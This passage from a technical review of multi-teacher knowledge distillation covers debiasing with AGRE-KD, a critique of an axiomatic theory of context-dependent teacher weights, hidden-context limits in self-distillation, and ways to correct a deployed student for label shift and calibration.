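Some imbalances between teachers don't depend on context and can be corrected with fixed weights. *Med-RADIO* (2026), which combines several medical models into one, divides each teacher's loss by the spread of that teacher's features, measured on 10,000 samples before training. This keeps a teacher with widely spread features from dominating, but it doesn't identify which teacher is right.

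### AGRE-KD: learning from disagreement with a biased model

A method called AGRE-KD needs no record of the context. In *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Kenfack, Aïvodji and Kahou favour the teachers that differ most from a model known to be biased. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train an additional model in the ordinary way, so that it picks up whatever shortcuts the training data offer.
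2. Compute $g_b$, the gradient that would move the student towards this biased model, and $g_k$, the gradient that would move it towards teacher $k$.
3. Give each teacher the weight
$$w_k = 1 - \frac{g_k \cdot g_b}{\|g_k\|\,\|g_b\|}$$
4. Multiply each teacher's distillation loss by its weight and update the student.

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. A teacher's weight is 0 if it pulls the student in the same direction as the biased model, 1 if it pulls at right angles, and 2 if it pulls in the opposite direction. One sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, but in both the formula and the abstract, teachers gain weight by deviating from the biased model.

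With only two classes, the rule is all or nothing for a single input. The gradient towards teacher $k$ is $(s - t_k)$, the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for one class, multiplied by a vector that depends only on the student and the input. All the gradients therefore lie along one line, so the cosine is either 1 or −1. It can take values in between only with more classes or when the gradients combine several inputs.

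If the student assigns a 30% probability to "waterbird" for the photograph of a waterbird on land and the biased model assigns 4%, the biased model would lower the student's probability. Teachers B and C, at 5% and 10%, would also lower it, and their weights are 0. Teacher A would raise it to 70% and has a weight of 2, so the target is 70%. No other rule applied to this photograph came close to that target without information about the group.

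The rule is less helpful where the shortcut gives the right answer. Suppose that for a waterbird on water, the student gives "waterbird" a probability of 90%, the biased model gives it 99%, and teachers A, B and C give it 85%, 98% and 97%. Only A has any weight, so the target is 85% instead of the 93% from plain averaging. A teacher that misclassified the bird for an unrelated reason would also have a weight of 2. The rule gives weight to disagreement whether or not the dissenting teacher is right, so it relies on the teachers being accurate in most other respects.

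If the weights are not rescaled to sum to one, they also change how much each example counts. Ten debiased teachers that all oppose the biased model on a photograph of a waterbird on land have a total weight of 20. The total is lower on an ordinary photograph, where some of them push the student in the same direction as the biased model. AGRE-KD would then give more weight to rare groups as well as to good teachers. Teacher weights that sum to one cannot increase the weight of rare groups.

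### How well AGRE-KD works

Kenfack and colleagues tested the method with ten teachers. The table gives worst-group accuracy with debiased teachers. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, and its groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. The last row shows a student-sized network that was debiased directly, without teachers.

| Training of the small network | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
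|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging of teachers | 82.9 | 83.4 | 75.0 |
| AGRE-KD | 87.9 | 91.9 | 75.9 |
| Debiased, no distillation | 86.7 | 88.9 | 76.5 |

AGRE-KD beat plain averaging by 5.0 points on Waterbirds, 8.5 on CelebA and 0.9 on CivilComments. But plain averaging is a poor baseline, because its students did worse on every dataset than the small network debiased directly. AGRE-KD beat that network by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 3.0 on CelebA, and was 0.6 behind it on CivilComments, so most of its gain over averaging was recovered accuracy that averaging had lost.

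If a small network can be debiased directly, the main reason to use AGRE-KD is its 3.0-point gain on CelebA. That gain requires training ten teachers and a biased model, and computing extra gradients throughout distillation. The case for AGRE-KD is stronger if the teachers already exist, or if the student has to learn from data without group labels, since AGRE-KD does not need those labels during distillation. Debiasing the teachers may still have required them.

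The result also depends on the mix of teachers. If all ten are biased, AGRE-KD can favour the least biased, but the target stays within the range of their predictions. On the waterbird photograph, ten teachers between 5% and 10% can't produce a target above 10%, so the student would have to learn the exception from the true label. If one teacher is debiased and predicts 70% while the other nine predict 7.5%, plain averaging gives a target of 13.8%, while AGRE-KD gives the nine no weight and produces a target of 70%.

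This may also help explain why AGRE-KD's students could outperform a majority vote of models, as Kenfack and colleagues report. When nine teachers agree, their prediction decides the vote, however accurate the tenth teacher is on the rare group.

AGRE-KD does not require the deployment proportions or the group of any input, but it assumes that the biased model's shortcut is the one that will fail. If the biased model relies on the background but the deployment images are blurred instead, disagreement with it is a poor guide to which teacher handles blur best. The biased model has probably also learned some valid features, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and a teacher can gain weight by disagreeing with predictions based on them.

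## What does the axiomatic theory of context weights prove?

Each method in the previous section has its own formula for weighting teachers. Flouro and Chadwick, whose paper supplied the emergency example, instead list properties that any weighting rule should have and derive results for all rules that have them. Under strong assumptions, they prove that such rules don't prevent a student from learning its target. They don't prove that the student will do better after a distribution shift, and their main convergence result fails when the student can't distinguish between contexts.

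### The axioms

Flouro and Chadwick define weights at three levels. Token weights depend on the input, the context and the candidate output, which for a language model is a token (a word or part of a word). Task weights depend on the task, such as translation, and context weights depend on the conditions of deployment. There are five axioms at each level. For the weight $w_k(c)$ of teacher $k$ in context $c$, they are:

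1. Normalisation: the weights of the $K$ teachers sum to one, so $\sum_k w_k(c) = 1$.
2. Positivity: every teacher has some weight, so $w_k(c) > 0$.
3. Boundedness: $w_{\min} \le w_k(c) \le w_{\max}$ for fixed limits, with $w_{\min} > 0$.
4. Continuity: $w_k(c)$ has no sudden jumps as $c$ changes.
5. Safety prioritisation: if teacher $k$ is safer than teacher $j$ on a designated set of safety-critical contexts, then $w_k(c) \ge w_j(c)$ for every context in that set.

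The designer has to choose the safety-critical contexts and the measure of safety.

Flouro and Chadwick leave open whether all the axioms are necessary. Positivity is not necessary, because boundedness already implies it. Continuity has no effect if the contexts are separate categories, such as "emergency" and "ordinary".

Boundedness restricts the weights a method can use. Flouro and Chadwick justify it with an example in which one teacher puts 95% probability on a wrong answer while its weight approaches one. A minimum weight of 0.2 for the other teacher prevents the first from setting the target almost alone. But the same minimum preserves a bad teacher's influence when the other teacher is right. It would rule out AGRE-KD's zero weights, which let the one debiased teacher set the target for the waterbird on land.

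Equal weights of $1/K$ satisfy all five axioms, including the safety axiom, which allows ties. Any guarantee that follows from the axioms alone therefore holds for plain averaging too, so it can't show that adaptive weights are better.

### Multiplying the three levels

To combine the levels, Flouro and Chadwick multiply each teacher's three weights and rescale the products to sum to one. For input $x$, candidate token $i$, task $m$ and context $c$,

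$$w_k(x,i,m,c) = \frac{w^{\text{tok}}_k(x,i,c)\; w^{\text{task}}_k(m)\; w^{\text{ctx}}_k(c)}{\sum_j w^{\text{tok}}_j(x,i,c)\; w^{\text{task}}_j(m)\; w^{\text{ctx}}_j(c)}$$

The combined weights are still bounded, but much more loosely. Suppose two teachers have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at all three levels. The products are 0.512 and 0.008, which normalise to 98.5% and 1.5%, so a minimum of 20% at each level guarantees only 1.5% overall. Flouro and Chadwick also limit the variance of the training gradients to $(w_{\max}/w_{\min})^2$ times its value under equal weights. In this example, that factor is 16 for a single level and 4,096 for the combined weights. The actual variance may be far lower, but a bound this loose is of little use.

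Token weights create a further problem, because a teacher can have a different weight for each candidate token. Suppose two teachers give three tokens probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The first teacher's weight is 0.9 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 0.5 for the third, and the second teacher gets the remaining weight for each token. The weighted probabilities are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.10, which sum to 1.56. Rescaling them gives the third token 6.4%, although both teachers gave it 10%, so the result is not the weighted average of the teachers' distributions that the theory requires. Weights that vary with the preceding text but not with the candidate token would avoid this.

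### The theorems and their assumptions

The student minimises the cross-entropy between its probabilities $s(\cdot|x)$ and the weighted target $q(\cdot|x,m,c)$, averaged over inputs, tasks and contexts. Flouro and Chadwick assume the weights are bounded and change no faster than a fixed rate as the input or context changes. They also assume the student can represent weighted averages of the teachers' distributions, and that its log-probabilities are smooth functions of its parameters $\theta$.

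Their convergence theorem covers stochastic gradient descent with a step size of $\eta_0/(1+n)$ at step $n$. It has three parts:

- The loss converges to a limit with probability one.
- At any point where the parameters accumulate, $\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,s)\big] = 0$, so the student matches its target.
- If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the expected excess loss is at most $C/n$ for some constant $C$.

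The proof of the second part is a sketch that treats a vanishing gradient as evidence of a match. A neural network's loss is generally not convex, so its gradient can also vanish at a saddle point or a poor local minimum. Flouro and Chadwick suggest penalizing large parameters to make the loss strongly convex. But such a penalty usually moves the minimum away from an exact match, which conflicts with the second part.

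The perturbation theorem also assumes strong convexity. If two sets of weights differ by at most $\delta$, the resulting students' parameters differ by at most a constant times $\delta$. This bound is useful when an engineer has to estimate the weights. For example, if a specialist gives an answer a probability of 90% and a generalist gives it 30%, an error of 0.05 in the specialist's weight moves the target by only three percentage points. The theorem does not show that either set of weights is good.

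Under another theorem, weights that change during training settle at a unique value if each update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of weights closer together. The theorem assumes this property. The supporting argument relies on the limit on how fast weights vary with inputs and contexts, but that limit doesn't cover how weights respond to their own previous values.

Under the safety result, a converged student's expected safety in critical contexts is at least that of the weighted teachers, provided that the safety measure is concave in the predicted probabilities and the context weights satisfy the safety axiom. This is trivial if the student matches its target exactly, because the student and target are then equally safe whatever the weights.

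The safety axiom gives a more useful result if safety is the probability of the right answer and the weights stay constant across the critical contexts. Weights in the same order as the teachers' scores then give an average score at least as high as equal weights do. For teachers scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 raise the average from 0.60 to 0.69. This helps only if the ranking remains correct in deployment.

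### A worked example, but no experiments

Flouro and Chadwick report no experiments and leave them to later work. Their only numerical example has two teachers and three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, of which $a$ is correct. The confident teacher's probabilities are (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and the uncertain teacher's are (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). Equal weights give $a$ a probability of 0.60. Flouro and Chadwick then weight each teacher by the inverse of its entropy and obtain 0.68.

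Their entropies, 0.68 and 1.52, are wrong. The correct values are 0.61 and 1.08 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or 0.88 and 1.56 bits. In either unit, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, and the probability of $a$ is

$$0.64 \times 0.8 + 0.36 \times 0.4 \approx 0.66$$

The improvement over equal weights is therefore about 9%, not the reported 13%. It depends on the confident teacher being right. If $b$ were the correct token, the same weights would lower its probability from 0.25 to 0.22.

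Flouro and Chadwick work for the company SparseTech and describe the work as "Patent Pending". They therefore have a commercial interest in the framework, although readers can check the mathematics themselves. Their companion paper, *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026), proves that several ways of combining teachers satisfy another set of five axioms.

The follow-up by Flouro and Chadwick (2026), *Post-Training Probability Manifold Correction via Structured SVD Pruning and Self-Referential Distillation*, does include experiments, in which a language model learns from its own earlier probabilities. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, fell from 35.9 to 21.8 without any compression. The model also trained on the true next words of text derived from Wikipedia and was tested on Wikipedia text, so training on similar material may explain part of the gain. The experiment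 used only one teacher, so it could not test weights between teachers.

### When the student cannot see the context

The target $q(\cdot|x,m,c)$ can depend on the context, but the student's prediction $s(\cdot|x)$ cannot, because the student receives only the input. Suppose the same ambiguous call is equally likely to come from an emergency context or an ordinary one. The weighted teachers give "send an ambulance" a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The student minimises its loss by learning the average, 0.6, which leaves an average divergence of

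$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(0.9\,\|\,0.6) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(0.3\,\|\,0.6) \approx \tfrac12(0.226 + 0.184) \approx 0.205 \text{ nats}$$

According to the convergence theorem, this should be zero, but neither further training nor a larger student would reduce it. The assumption that the student can represent averages of the teachers doesn't solve the problem. It could mean that the student can match the target in every context, but then the theorem doesn't apply to this call or to any other input whose target depends on a hidden context. If it means only that the student can match some average for each input, the theorem is false.

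The safety result fails here too. Suppose sending an ambulance is the right answer in the emergency context, and safety is the probability of giving the right answer. The weighted teachers then score 0.9 in that context and the student scores 0.6.

The student's average also reflects how common each context was in training. If 5% of these calls came from emergencies, the student would learn $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.33$. If their share rose to 60% in deployment, the best single answer would be 0.66.

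Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove a general version of this result for language models that teach themselves. The teacher is the same model as the student, but it also sees a reference solution. If $C$ is the hidden information, $X$ the input and $Y$ the output, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y;C\,|\,X)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the student's divergence from the target, averaged over $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C|X)$ measures how much information the teacher's output gives about $C$ once the input is known, and no change to the student can reduce it. In the ambulance example it is 0.205 nats. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the same result and adds that averaging the targets can only increase the student's uncertainty. In the example, the average of the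 two targets has an entropy of 0.67 nats, while the targets themselves have a mean entropy of 0.47 nats.

Yang and colleagues' measurements agree with the theory. When the teacher saw a solution hidden from the student, the divergence between them fell for a few steps and then stayed near its starting level, whereas it fell steadily when both saw the same input. With the hidden solution, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined, and the student began to refer to a "reference solution" that it could not see. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the gradients from individual examples, which still depend on the hidden solutions even though those effects cancel on average. Hidden contexts such as hospitals might do less damage of this kind, because thousands of inputs share each context, whereas a reference solution belongs to one problem and a model can memorise it.

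Imitating an averaged target can also make a student act poorly. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a student that starts in the middle of a line of squares with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student sees only nearby squares, so it learns by imitation to step left or right at random. If the ends are 10 squares away and the student can see one square ahead, it takes an average of 81 steps to come within sight of an end, while a student that ignored the teacher and always walked right would take nine.

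The most direct fix is to give the student the context as an input. It could then learn 0.9 for one context and 0.3 for the other, as long as the context occurred in training and is known when the model is used. The student could also infer the context. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes a method called RMA in which the student learns to reconstruct the hidden information from its own history. Similarly, a dispatch model could use calls from the past hour to detect a disaster.

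Other repairs change what the teacher contributes. *RAIL* (2026) restricts the teacher to acting on information that the student can also recover. For teacher weights, this means the weights can depend only on the input, which closes the gap but loses whatever the hidden context would have added. Yang and colleagues encourage or discourage a response based on whether its final answer is correct, and use the teacher only to determine how much to adjust each token.

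Hossain and colleagues keep the hidden information but apply the teacher mainly to attempts that reached the right answer, where that information makes little difference. When they interrupted failed attempts by a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the model went on to the right answer 37% of the time alone and 77% of the time with the reference solution. For successful attempts, the figures were 95% and 99%. Their full method also gives the teacher one of the student's other attempts instead of the reference solution. It raised average accuracy on three mathematics competitions by 0.6 points over ordinary self-distillation for this model and by 3.1 points for one with 8 billion parameters, but it requires generating more attempts. By analogy, a designer could use context-specific targets only for inputs that make the context reasonably clear.

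### When multiplication reverses a safety ordering

The safety axiom applies to the context weights, but the student learns from the product of all three levels. Suppose teacher 1 is safer in emergencies, with context weights of (0.6, 0.4), while teacher 2 is better at the task, with task weights of (0.2, 0.8). If the token weights are equal, they cancel, and the final weights are

$$\frac{(0.6 \times 0.2,\; 0.4 \times 0.8)}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{(0.12,\; 0.32)}{0.44} \approx (0.27,\; 0.73)$$

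The less safe teacher has almost three quarters of the combined weight, even though each level satisfies its own axioms. Flouro and Chadwick prove that the combined weights are normalised and bounded, but not that they preserve the safety ordering. Preserving that ordering here would require context weights of at least four to one in favour of teacher 1, instead of three to two.

A designer could impose the ordering on the final weights in safety-critical contexts. The closest permitted weights to (0.27, 0.73) are (0.5, 0.5), which would reduce task performance somewhat. If contexts vary continuously, the correction would also have to phase in, or the weights would jump at the edge of the critical set. The designer could instead require the task and token weights to follow the safety ordering in those contexts, because multiplying weights that share an ordering preserves it. The task weights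 would then have to depend on the context, which they currently don't.

Even the right ordering offers limited protection when there are several teachers. Suppose the safest teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and has a weight of 0.4, while two others give it 0.1 and have weights of 0.3 each. The target then gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.42. Requiring a weight of at least 0.8 for the safest teacher would raise this to at least 0.74, but only a designer confident in the safety ranking should do so.

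### From training to deployment

The convergence theorem averages over the training distribution. If the student matched its target exactly on every training input, the match would carry over to any deployment distribution that the training data covered. Real students match only approximately, and a shift can magnify the remaining error. If $M$ is the largest importance weight, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,s)\big] \le M\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,s)\big]$$

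In the emergency example, $M$ is 12. An average divergence of 0.01 nats in training might come entirely from emergencies. The divergence on emergencies would then be 0.20 nats, and the deployment average would be 0.12 nats. Flouro and Chadwick's theorem has no such term. Adding one would repair this part of the argument for known or limited changes in proportions, but not for new kinds of input, for which $M$ is infinite.

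Their safety threshold has a similar weakness. Flouro and Chadwick suggest that users set a minimum expected safety and rely on suitable weights to maintain it under deployment shift. Their measure gives a score of 1 whenever the correct answer is not safety-critical. If emergencies are the critical cases and the student's average safety on them is 0.7, its overall score is 0.985 in training and 0.82 in deployment. The student would meet a threshold of 0.95 in training but miss it in deployment. Setting a separate threshold for each critical context would prevent this effect of changing proportions.

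These repairs limit how far the student can be from its target, but the target may be wrong. A guarantee for deployment also has to cover how accurate the combined teachers are in that setting.

### Guarantees for unknown mixtures

Rival theories address this question directly. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, consider several training domains, each with a predictor whose loss on its own domain is at most $\epsilon$. Deployment is an unknown mixture of those domains. They prove that even in very simple cases no fixed weighted average of the predictors performs well, and propose weights that depend on where an input probably came from. If $D_k(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in domain $k$, then, leaving out a small smoothing term,

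$$a_k(x) = \frac{z_k D_k(x)}{\sum_j z_j D_j(x)}$$

Suppose an emergency specialist assigns probability 0.9 to the right answer on an emergency call and an ordinary model assigns it 0.1. Equal weights give a combined probability of 0.5. If the call is nine times as likely in the emergency domain as in the ordinary model's domain and the constants $z_k$ are equal, the specialist's weight is 0.9 and the combined probability is 0.82.

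Hoffman and colleagues prove that $z$ can be chosen so that the loss on every mixture of the training domains is at most $\epsilon$ plus an arbitrarily small amount. The simplest version assumes that $p(y|x)$ is the same in all domains. For cross-entropy with probabilities that sum to one, they also require every input–label pair to have some minimum probability in each domain. Their algorithm searches for a $z$ that makes the losses equal across the domains. It may stop at a local optimum, but a simple test can check whether the solution is the best one.

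This approach also avoids the hidden-context problem because the weights depend only on the input, which the student sees. However, $D_k(x)$ is hard to estimate, especially for images or text. Hoffman and colleagues extend their bounds to estimated densities and to targets outside the set of mixtures, adding terms that grow with the mismatch. The guarantee covers the combined predictor, not a student distilled from it. An engineer could measure the student's divergence from the combined predictor on each training domain. The largest of these figures is an upper bound on the divergence for every mixture of those domains.

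Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, apply related ideas to language models. Their "gate" weights several fixed expert models according to the input and trains in the manner of group DRO, with domains as the groups. They prove that some gate satisfies a bound for every mixture $\lambda$ of the training domains:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_g) \le \log\sum_k e^{\epsilon_k} - H_{\text{overlap}} - \mathrm{JSD}_\lambda$$

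Here $p_\lambda$ is the mixture, $\pi_g$ the gated model and $\epsilon_k$ the error of expert $k$ on its own domain. The term $H_{\text{overlap}}$ is larger when the experts cover similar text. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $\mathrm{JSD}_\lambda$ measures how much the domains in the mixture differ. For three perfect experts on non-overlapping domains, the bound is zero for an equal mixture and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats for any single domain.

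Cortes and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to argue that a gate has an advantage over a single model trained on all the data. They show that the single model's average loss across domains can't fall below that divergence. But the same limit applies to the gated model, because the identity behind it holds for any probability distribution. They also prove that fixed weights have a worst-domain divergence of at least $\log\sum_k e^{\epsilon_k}$ when domains do not overlap. With three perfect experts, this bound is $\ln 3$, and an input-dependent gate can't go below it either. Any model has to divide a total probability of one between the three domains, so at least one domain gets a third or less and has a divergence of at least $\ln 3$. That divergence is for a whole text, so over 1,000 tokens it averages about 0.001 nats per token.

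The measured advantage was much larger. On Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages, the gated model averaged a loss per token of 4.99, compared with 5.13 for a single model of about the same total size, 20 million parameters. A mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch, which sends tokens to different parts of one network, scored 5.08. When the data split varied between runs, the gated model averaged 5.09 and the single model 5.31, but with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.26. Cortes and colleagues suggest that separate training may have prevented code and prose from interfering with each other. They acknowledge that their convergence proofs require convexity and so do not cover neural gates.

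Cortes and colleagues also distil the gate into a router that reads only the preceding text, which makes the gate practical for generating text. In a synthetic test with two contradictory rules for continuing a sequence, the router performed almost as well as the original gate. The deployed system still includes the experts, so this distillation does not produce a small student.

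## Can a deployed student be corrected when class frequencies change?

When only the class frequencies change, engineers can often correct a deployed student by rescaling its output probabilities, without retraining it or using its teachers. They need to know the new frequencies, which they usually have to estimate without labels. The correction also requires the student's probabilities to be accurate, which distillation does not guarantee.

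### The correction from Bayes' rule

Label shift leaves $p(x|y)$ unchanged. Bayes' rule gives this quantity for both distributions, so

$$\frac{p_{\text{train}}(y|x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)} = \frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(y|x)\,p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{deploy}}(y)}$$

Solving for the probability needed in deployment gives

$$p_{\text{deploy}}(y|x) = p_{\text{train}}(y|x)\;\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}\;\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}$$

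The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) derives the same rule, but a line in its appendix states that $p(y|x)$ stays the same. This must be a slip for $p(x|y)$, because if $p(y|x)$ stayed the same, there would be nothing to correct.

Suppose a student gives a call a 30% chance of being an emergency, and emergencies have risen from 5% of calls in training to 60% in deployment. Multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one gives $0.30 \times 12 = 3.6$ for an emergency and $0.70 \times 0.42 \approx 0.29$ for a non-emergency, so the corrected probability of an emergency is $3.6/(3.6+0.29) \approx 0.92$. The correction multiplies every call's odds of being an emergency by 28.5, so any call that the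 student gives more than a 3.4% chance is now more likely than not to be an emergency.

The old frequencies in the formula must be the ones the student's outputs reflect. If class weights during training had already adapted the student to the new mixture, a second correction would push this call from 92% to 99.7%. Sipka and colleagues found that, even without such weights, a network's average prediction on its training set usually measured the old frequencies better than label counts did. They trained a network on a long-tailed version of Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and tested it on equally common classes. Accuracy was 25.1% without correction, 28.0% with label counts and 33.0% with average predictions. The choice could matter for a distilled student too, because its average prediction partly reflects its teacher's.

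Correcting the outputs also worked better than retraining. On the long-tailed ImageNet, again with balanced test classes, the correction raised accuracy from 34.3% to 37.3%, while a network retrained on images sampled in the new proportions reached 30.0%. Sipka and colleagues ran each retraining only once, but the correction was more accurate on every dataset they tried. Retraining may have done worse because sampling rare classes more often means repeating the same few images.

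### Estimating the new frequencies from the student's answers

Suppose that on held-out labelled calls the student flags 80% of emergencies and 10% of other calls. Under label shift these rates stay the same in deployment. If emergencies make up a share $\pi$ of deployed calls, the student flags a share $0.80\pi + 0.10(1-\pi)$. If it actually flags 52%, then

$$\pi = \frac{0.52 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.60$$

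With more than two classes, the rates form a confusion matrix $C$, in which $C_{ik}$ is the rate at which the student answers $i$ when the true class is $k$. The shares of the student's answers are then $C\pi$, where $\pi$ is now a list of class frequencies. The engineer solves for $\pi$.

Dividing by 0.70 magnifies sampling error. With 500 deployed calls, the standard error of the estimate is about 3 percentage points. For a weak student that flags 55% of emergencies and 45% of other calls, it would be about 22 points. The flagging rates are also uncertain. If the 80% rate was measured on only 50 held-out emergencies, its standard error is nearly 6 points.

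The equations can also have an impossible solution. If the student flagged only 6% of deployed calls, less than its false-alarm rate, the estimated share of emergencies would be −6%. Sipka and colleagues avoid this by considering only valid frequencies and choosing those that make the observed answers most likely. The constraint is especially useful with many classes. On the long-tailed ImageNet, with average probabilities in place of counted answers, the unconstrained solution lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 23.9%, while the constrained one raised it to 35.9%.

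### Expectation-maximisation

The expectation-maximisation (EM) method uses the student's probabilities themselves:

1. Start with the training frequencies as a guess.
2. Use the guess to correct the student's probabilities for every deployed input.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the student gives each call it flags about a 30% probability of being an emergency, and every other call 1.2%. These probabilities are accurate for its flagging rates when 5% of calls are emergencies. If it flags 52% of calls, the estimated share of emergencies rises from 5% to 16%, 33%, 46% and 53% over successive updates, and eventually settles at 60%.

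Sipka and colleagues found that EM did slightly better than their constrained method when few deployed images were available, and slightly worse when there were more. When there are extremely few, they recommend not adjusting the outputs. In a test on 2,072 plant photographs, EM raised the accuracy of a classifier covering 10,000 species from 38.0% to 41.4%.

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add a prior distribution to EM. The prior acts like imaginary extra inputs from each class, and the method adjusts their number as the estimate changes. They report frequency estimates up to 40% closer to the truth than earlier methods produced, measured by KL divergence. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. In one test on CIFAR-100, their method reduced the divergence from 0.190 with plain EM to 0.079, but accuracy went from 63.4%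 to 63.3%. Moderate errors in the frequencies often leave decisions unchanged. For example, estimating 55% emergencies instead of 60% would lower the corrected probability that a flagged call is an emergency only from 92% to 91%.

### Accuracy can rise while recall falls

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere corrected image classifiers after simulated changes in class frequencies. Under the most extreme changes, correction raised accuracy slightly but significantly lowered average recall, which is the share of each class that the classifier identifies correctly, averaged across classes. Under milder changes, correction made an insignificant difference to accuracy. They conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers to new class frequencies are not consistently effective.

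However, the fall in recall results from the rule and doesn't necessarily mean that the rule has malfunctioned. If emergencies dropped from 5% of calls to 1%, a call rated 60% likely to be one would fall to 22% after correction. A student that flags calls above 50% would then miss that call if it were a real emergency, but it would also raise fewer false alarms and, if its probabilities were accurate, make fewer errors in total.

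If missing an emergency is worse than a false alarm, the dispatch centre should keep the correction and lower the threshold. When a miss is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag every call with a corrected probability above $1/(1+r)$. At $r=20$ the threshold is 4.8%, so the call at 22% would still get an ambulance.

### When the frequencies keep changing

EM works on a batch of inputs, but a disease outbreak or a wave of fraud may change the frequencies before a batch is complete. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, therefore updates the estimate after every input:

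$$\hat\pi_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\pi_t + \alpha\,e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest evidence about the frequency, and $\alpha$, set to 0.05, determines how quickly old evidence loses weight. After a sudden jump, about 21% of the original gap between the estimate and the true frequency remains after 30 inputs, and 8% after 50. This agrees with a simulation in which the rarer class jumped from 3% to 12% of inputs and the estimate lagged by 30 to 50 steps. With a larger $\alpha$, the estimate would catch up sooner but fluctuate more.

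Part of the evidence is the share of the last 100 inputs that are more typical of the rarer class than of the other. This share differs from the rarer class's true frequency even when the student's probabilities are perfect. In the emergency example, the flagged calls are the ones more typical of emergencies, and they make up 13.5% of calls when only 5% are emergencies. The convergence proof does not account for this difference. Correcting the share with the confusion matrix would remove it.

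The measured advantage is also smaller for someone who deploys a single student. On a biological dataset in which the rare class became about four times as common, Alsulaimawi's ensemble of five networks had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the confusion-matrix method. A single network with online updates scored 0.57, so nearly all of the gain came from the ensemble.

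Hu and Barria's online version likewise processes one input at a time. In the CIFAR-100 test above, its estimate diverged from the true frequencies by 0.108, worse than the batch version's 0.079 but better than plain EM's 0.190. One parameter sets how far the estimate moves after each input. The estimate reacts slowly when the steps are small and drifts when the parameter allows large ones.

### Why calibration matters

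The confusion-matrix method can work even when the student's probabilities are wrong, as long as its answers follow the same pattern in deployment as on held-out data. EM assumes the probabilities are correct. Suppose an overconfident student squares the correct odds, so that a flagged call gets a probability of 15% instead of 30% and the other calls get almost zero. If the threshold moves so that the student still flags the same calls, the confusion-matrix method still estimates that 60% of calls are emergencies. EM estimates 32%, and the corrected probability that a flagged call is an emergency is 61% instead of 92%.

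Zhang, Batista and Kanhere measured how calibration affects these estimates and tested their own estimator, LEIP. LEIP counts the classes of the most confident predictions, then goes through the remaining inputs in order of confidence, correcting each prediction with the frequencies counted so far. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, in the estimated ratios of new to old class frequencies on CIFAR-10 under strong label shift. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. The bias-corrected version also adds a constant for each class. Vector scaling adds these constants too, but multiplies each class's logit by its own factor.

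| Calibration | Confusion matrix | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Vector scaling | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The confusion matrix was clearly the best choice without calibration but the worst with vector scaling, although counting the uncalibrated classifier's answers had an error of 50.1. The choice of calibration mattered far more than the choice between EM and LEIP.

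The more flexible calibration methods can reduce accuracy when some classes are rare in training. On the long-tailed ImageNet, Sipka and colleagues found that bias-corrected calibration lowered accuracy after EM from 34.6% to 27.3%, compared with 34.3% for the uncorrected network. They suggest that the class-specific constants can overfit errors on the validation set. Their constrained confusion-matrix method reached 35.9% with or without calibration.

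### Recalibrating a distilled student

Standard distillation transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration, according to *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026). In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found that the overconfident part of expected calibration error was 16.9% and 11.1% in two distilled students on CIFAR-100. When they softened the teacher's probabilities before distillation to reduce its overconfidence, these figures fell to 8.5% and 2.9%, and the students became slightly more accurate.

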